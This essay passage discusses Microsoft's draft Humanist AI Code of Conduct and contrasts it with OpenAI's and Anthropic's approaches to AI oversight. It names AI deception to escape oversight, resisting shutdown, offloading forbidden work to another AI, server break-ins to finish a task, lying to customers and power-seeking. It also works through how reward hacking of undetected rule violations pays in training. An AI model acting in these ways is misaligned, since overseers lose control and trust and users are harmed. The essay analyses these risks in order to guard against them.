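On 14 September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, 37 pages long (Revell, 2026), for the models it builds itself. Reece (2026), a blogger who likes the draft, quotes its opening premise that "people matter more than AI" and that technology exists to advance human civilisation. Microsoft has therefore based its rules for its own models on Premise 1. Reece reads the draft's opening premise as a rejection of the idea that AI could ever be humanity's peer.

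*Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) describes the rules. Some are red lines that neither customers nor businesses using the models can override, such as the bans on helping with cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Models must not deceive people to escape oversight, or resist when authorised people correct them or shut them down. They must also stay within the bounds that operators set and not expand their goals on their own initiative. If a model delegates work to another AI, that AI must have limits at least as strict. This last rule is sensible, because otherwise a model could follow every rule itself and delegate the forbidden part of the job to another AI.

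The draft also puts human control above finishing the task. BNN Bloomberg reports that models are to treat any violation of the code as a failure, which Microsoft intends as a way to stop AI from going to dangerous lengths to finish a job. A model that could retrieve a file only by breaking into a server would have to give up on retrieving it. This directly addresses the problem in Wiener's bottle factory example, because it makes the owner's goal less important than the owner's ability to step in.

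How well the rule works will depend on how Microsoft trains its models to follow it. Suppose a model gets one point for finishing a task and nothing for failing, and it can finish a certain task only by breaking a rule. It gets nothing if it gives up honestly or if graders catch it breaking the rule, but it gets a point if they miss the violation. Even if graders catch 90% of violations, cheating earns a tenth of a point on average, so training will still slightly favour it. To prevent this, graders must penalise the violations they catch enough that cheating scores lower on average than honest failure. If they catch a share *d* of violations, the penalty must be greater than (1 − *d*) / *d* points. That is about 0.11 points if they catch 90% of violations and 9 points if they catch 10%, and no penalty is large enough if they catch none.

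OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published six weeks after Microsoft's draft, draws the line between judgement and obedience differently. It explains that as models become more capable, they need to go beyond the specific instructions they receive and understand what people intend, while remaining faithful to human oversight. This approach is better suited to the bottle factory, where the owner's instructions were the problem, while Microsoft's is better for an agent that has misunderstood what people intend and is sure that it hasn't. A company would like its models to interpret instructions generously and limits strictly, but an instruction often contains a limit. For example, "Book me the cheapest flight" may or may not permit an itinerary with two changes and a night in an airport.

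Microsoft and Anthropic also disagree about what they are making. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes Claude in terms normally used for people, such as "virtue" and "wisdom", partly because the company thinks some human qualities may be desirable in an AI. BNN Bloomberg reports that Anthropic is "deeply uncertain" whether Claude can develop sentience or moral status, whereas Microsoft says its AI is not conscious and rejects the idea that models might deserve welfare or rights. If Microsoft is wrong, Wiener's other complaint about slavery, that it is cruel, might apply to AI as well. But knowing whether a machine is conscious wouldn't be enough to determine whether people can control it.

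Microsoft asked for public comments on the draft code over six weeks and plans to use a revised version to guide its models from 2027. The draft is evidence of what the company wants, but Microsoft will have to train models on the code and test them to find out what they do.

### What buyers pay for

A woman who asks an AI to arrange her holiday doesn't want it to consult her about every train, because then she might as well book the holiday herself. The obvious objection to keeping AI a tool is that buyers pay for autonomy, so a company that restricts its models will lose customers to one that doesn't. A code that binds only Microsoft can't solve this problem. Suleyman admits that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and calls this a collective action problem that companies and governments will have to solve together.

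But the woman is paying for a holiday she doesn't have to organise, not for autonomy as such, and she will be furious if the AI books the wrong country. Customers want an agent that works out how to do what they asked and respects their limits. None of them would pay extra for one that decided they shouldn't travel. Commercial pressure therefore favours machines that choose their own means much more than machines that choose their own ends, and the danger it creates is mostly the one Wiener described.

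The market also protects buyers better than it protects everyone else. A firm might be pleased with an agent that won customers by lying to them. And buyers can punish only the faults they discover in time. A customer can return a robot that breaks dishes, but she can't learn from reviews that a model will try to seize power in ten years, and the company that sold it may not know either.
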